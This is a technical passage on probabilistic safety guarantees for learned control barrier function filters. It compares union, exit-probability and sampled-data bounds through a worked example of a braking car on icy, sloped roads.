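The uniform error bounds for Gaussian processes hold at all states together. The unknown dynamics are a fixed function, so if they lie within the error band everywhere, they do so for the whole run, however long it is. Jagtap and colleagues use such a bound to guarantee safety for all time with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and ε is the failure probability for each component of the dynamics. With two state variables and ε = 1%, this is about 98%.

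A union bound adds up the failure probabilities of the individual steps. It holds even when the failures depend on each other, but for 500 steps with a 1% failure probability each, the sum is 500%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee with this bound that the condition holds at all 500 steps with probability at least 99%, the designer has to reduce the failure probability at each step to 0.002%.

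The effect of this reduction depends on the method. The Gaussian multiplier rises from 2.33 to 4.11. For the car with worn brakes on the slope, at 15 metres and 10 m/s and with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the projected residual, this raises the required braking command only from 4.04 to 4.26 m/s². With Cantelli's inequality, the multiplier rises from 9.95 to 224, and the filter would require a command of 32 m/s² for the same car. A conformal margin would need at least 49,999 scores, which take more than eight minutes to collect at 100 per second.

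This also limits the guarantee of Neural Barriers. Pan and colleagues describe their filter as safe at all times with the chosen probability, but their conformal bound holds with that probability for only one new error. Extending the guarantee to a whole run would require a further argument, such as a union bound over its steps.

### Bounding the probability of ever leaving

A union bound counts every failed check as a failure of the whole run. Cosner and colleagues instead bound the exit probability, the probability that h becomes negative at any of the next K steps. They use the same condition as PECTS, E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ κh(x_k), with the expectation conditioned on everything that has happened so far.

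The theorem requires two bounds that hold at every step. The next value of h can fall below its expected value by at most δ, and its variance is at most σ².

The proof multiplies h at step k by κ^(K−k). This weight grows from step to step and offsets the decline that the filter permits, so the expected weighted value never falls. It starts at κ^K h(x₀), and if the machine leaves the safe set it becomes negative. Only noise can cause such a fall. Freedman's inequality, from 1975, limits the probability that random changes of limited size and total variance add up to a given amount. The result is:

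exit probability ≤ (V/(A + V))^(A+V) · e^A

Here A = κ^K h(x₀)/δ is the starting reserve that remains after K steps of the permitted decline, divided by the largest shortfall δ. V = Kσ²/δ² is the total variance over those steps, divided by δ².

Suppose the car starts with h = 5 on a road where patchy ice changes the car's acceleration at random every 0.1 seconds. The change averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and never exceeds 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, this gives σ = 0.2 metres and δ = 0.4 metres. Let κ be 0.95, and assume the brakes are strong enough to meet the condition at every step. Over 20 steps, or two seconds, A is 4.48 and V is 5, so the exit probability is at most 20%.

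A small refinement reduces this to 5.5%. The weights also shrink the effect of noise early in the run, so (1 − κ^(2K))/(1 − κ²) can replace K in the formula for V. For the car, this replaces 20 with 8.9. The table shows how the refined bound changes when one setting changes at a time:

| Setting | Bound on the exit probability |
|---|---|
| h = 5 m at the start, 20 steps, σ = 0.2 m, κ = 0.95 | 5.5% |
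| h = 10 m at the start | 0.01% |
| 10 steps | 0.03% |
| 40 steps | 65% |
| σ = 0.1 m | 0.1% |
| κ = 0.9 | 51% |

A longer run raises the bound because more noise accumulates and the filter lets the expected value of h fall further, to 36% of its starting value after 20 steps and 13% after 40. A smaller κ makes the filter more permissive, so the expected value of h can fall faster, which also raises the bound. The calculation overstates the risk somewhat, because it treats the car as still travelling at 10 m/s at the end of the run. By then the car would be slower, and the same noise would affect h less.

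Other bounds are less informative here. An older bound, based on Ville's inequality, requires an upper limit on h and cannot go below 64% in this case. Input-to-state safety assumes the largest shortfall at every step and shows only that h stays above −3.3 metres during the two seconds.

Cosner and colleagues tested their bound on a system with one state variable, κ = 0.99 and runs of up to 400 steps, using three noise distributions. In 1,000 simulated runs with each distribution, the observed frequencies stayed below the bound, often far below it. The bound requires only upper limits on the shortfall and the variance, so it remains valid if the noise distribution changes within those limits.

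### Noise without a hard limit

Gaussian noise can make h fall short by any amount, so no finite δ holds with certainty. Kaypak and colleagues first avoid this by designing their barrier network to output only values between −1 and 1. Then δ = 2 is always valid, but it equals the whole range of h, so the resulting bound is very loose.

Their extension lets the designer choose a smaller δ and pay for the cases that exceed it:

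exit probability ≤ (refined bound for δ) + Kζ(δ)

The function ζ(δ) limits the probability that the shortfall in one step exceeds δ. For Gaussian noise, the paper uses ζ(δ) = e^(−δ²/(2σ²)). If the ice on the car's road causes Gaussian noise with the same σ, δ = 0.4 gives a useless bound on the exit probability, because the second term alone is 2.7, which is greater than 1. With δ = 0.8, the second term falls to 0.7% and the first is 10.3%, so the exit probability is at most 11%.

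Kaypak and colleagues evaluated both bounds along one run of their simulated car-like robot. The original bound stayed close to 100% throughout. The new bound was close to zero when looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead, but when looking 40 and 50 steps ahead, it rose whenever the robot came near a wall. They used the true noise distribution, which a robot with learned dynamics would not have.

An episode of this task lasts 1,000 steps. With κ = 0.95, the factor κ^K is then about 5 × 10⁻²³, so neither bound could be useful for a whole episode, although the robot was never unsafe in the tests. Kaypak and colleagues identify this dependence on the horizon as a subject for further work.

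### Noise averages out and model error does not

The effect of noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a constant error grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 20 steps, random pushes of 0.2 metres from the ice add up to a standard deviation of 0.9 metres in h, but a model error that lowers h by 0.2 metres at every step lowers it by 4 metres in total.

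Cosner and colleagues' proof also covers a constant error if the designer knows its size. Suppose the expected value of h can fall short of the condition by up to c at each step. The reserve κ^K h(x₀) then shrinks by c(1 − κ^K)/(1 − κ). If the road also slopes downhill and the filter's model omits the slope, the car accelerates by an extra 0.5 m/s², so c is 0.1 metres at 10 m/s. This error is half the standard deviation of the noise, but it raises the bound from 5.5% to 73%. A filter that adds c to the required value of h at every step restores the 5.5% bound.

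| Bound | What it assumes about a fixed model error | What it assumes about noise in the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all states | The dynamics satisfy the norm bound or are a draw from the prior | There is none, or a separate margin covers it |
| Union over steps | The failure probability at each step already includes it | The same |
| Exit probability | The filter has enough slack to cover it, or its effect is at most c per step | Its variance is limited, and so are its shortfalls or their tail |

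Wang and colleagues compute in advance how likely the machine is to stay safe for a given time from each state, and their controller keeps this probability from falling too low. The condition that enforces this is linear in the action for control-affine systems, so checking it takes little computation. But the method treats unmodelled dynamics as random noise that is independent from moment to moment, so a constant error, such as weak brakes, could make the computed probabilities too high.

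PECTS has a similar weakness in its planning. For each simulated path, the controller picks a new network from its ensemble at every step. Suppose five networks predict brake strengths of 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%. Over 25 steps, nearly every simulated path has an average strength close to 90%, and almost none simulates brakes that stay at 80%. If the controller kept the same network for a whole path, a fifth of the paths would do so. The safety check partly compensates, because the controller rejects a sequence of actions if any simulated step fails the barrier condition.

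A designer can combine two of the bounds, using a uniform bound to set a margin for the model error and the exit-probability bound to cover only the noise. If the uniform bound fails with probability 1%, the total risk for the car on the icy slope is at most 1% plus 5.5%, or 6.5%, provided the brakes can supply the extra margin.

### What happens between two checks

The theorems behind the continuous barrier condition assume that it holds at every instant. A real filter checks it every T seconds and holds the action constant in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that satisfying the condition only at the checks is not enough to guarantee safety, and they derive margins to account for the time between checks.

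Breeden and colleagues tighten the standard correction to l₁TΔ, where T is the time between checks. Δ is the highest speed at which the state can change, so TΔ bounds how far the state can move before the next check. The constant l₁ is a sum of Lipschitz constants that bounds how much the barrier condition can change per unit of distance. A second correction uses the second derivative of h. If h'' is never below −η, a margin of ½Tη is enough, with α(h) = γh/T and γ between 0 and 1. They prove that this margin is at most half of l₁TΔ.

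For the car at speeds up to 10 m/s, l₁ is 4.2, Δ is 11.2 and η is 10. With good brakes and α(h) = h, the filter without a correction requires braking of 2.5 m/s² at 15 metres and 10 m/s. With the corrections it requires:

| Time between checks | Margin l₁TΔ | Margin ½Tη |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.87 m/s² | 2.75 m/s² |
| 0.01 s | 2.74 m/s² | 2.53 m/s² |

Both corrections are larger than this state requires. η comes from full acceleration. While the car brakes at a constant rate, h'' is never negative, so h' does not decrease before the next check. In simulations by Breeden and colleagues, a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation reached their goals with the new margins in cases where an older, larger margin prevented them from doing so.

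The exit-probability bounds cover only the check times. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) also covers the time between checks for systems without noise, by comparing h at consecutive checks and adding a buffer for how h may change between them. The car needs only a small buffer, because if h is zero or positive at two checks 0.1 seconds apart, it cannot fall below −1.6 millimetres between them. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows such small breaches and proves that the system stays in a slightly enlarged set if the checks are frequent enough.

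All these corrections need constants that describe the true dynamics. Dhiman and colleagues derive them from the learned model and calculate how long the filter may hold an action. If the barrier condition holds with a reserve of 0.5, the car at 15 metres may hold its action for about 11 milliseconds. Their proof leaves out the change in the gradient of h during this time, so a strongly curved barrier may need more frequent checks. In their vehicle simulation, the Lipschitz constant from the theory was a few orders of magnitude larger than a numerical estimate, so the permitted times are much shorter than necessary.

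### The filter changes which states the machine visits

Engineers often measure a model's errors without the filter, then use those errors to set the filter's margin. But the filter changes the car's actions, and therefore the states that follow. Suppose 95% of the car's calibration records come from ordinary driving, with errors below 0.1 m/s², and 5% come from hard braking, with errors of 0.5 m/s². A 90% conformal margin is then below 0.1 m/s². Whenever the filter makes the car brake hard, the error exceeds the margin, even though the margin covered at least 90% of the calibration records.

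*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used data of this kind on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A neural network controls how the robot walks, and the filter adjusts the velocity commands sent to this network. A second network learned the distribution of the difference between commanded and actual motion. It was trained on about six minutes of walking with each of two walking controllers, without obstacles and with unfiltered commands.

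The designer chooses an acceptable exit probability for the next K steps, and the filter uses Freedman's inequality to find the κ that achieves it. The filter calculates a new κ after each block of K steps, and a union bound adds the risks of the blocks. In the simulation, a block had 10 steps and a run had 2,000, so a risk of 1% per block gives a bound of 200% for the run. If a block starts close to the boundary, even κ = 1 may leave the risk above the target.

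In the simulation, Yang and colleagues found that the share of time steps with h < 0 was well below the target probability. But the theorem concerns the probability of leaving the safe set at least once, which can be much higher than that share. On the physical robot, the filter avoided obstacles that an ordinary barrier filter either hit or took almost twice as long to pass. They report no failure rate for these trials and don't compare the network's prediction errors with the filter on and off. The trials therefore show that the filter can work after such a shift, but not how much the shift affects its error estimates.

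In a cruise-control test by Castañeda and colleagues, the filter failed after learning only from ordinary driving, which is more direct evidence that such data can be inadequate. Pan and colleagues also attribute large errors in earlier adaptive filters to differences between the training data and the conditions of use. They recalibrate the filter while it runs, which kept the measured coverage close to or above its target in their simulations.

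Recalibration has to be repeated after each change to the filter, because each new margin changes which states the machine visits. A uniform bound avoids this cycle because it covers every state, whatever the filter does. However, the machine may then reach states with so little data that the margin leaves no permitted action.
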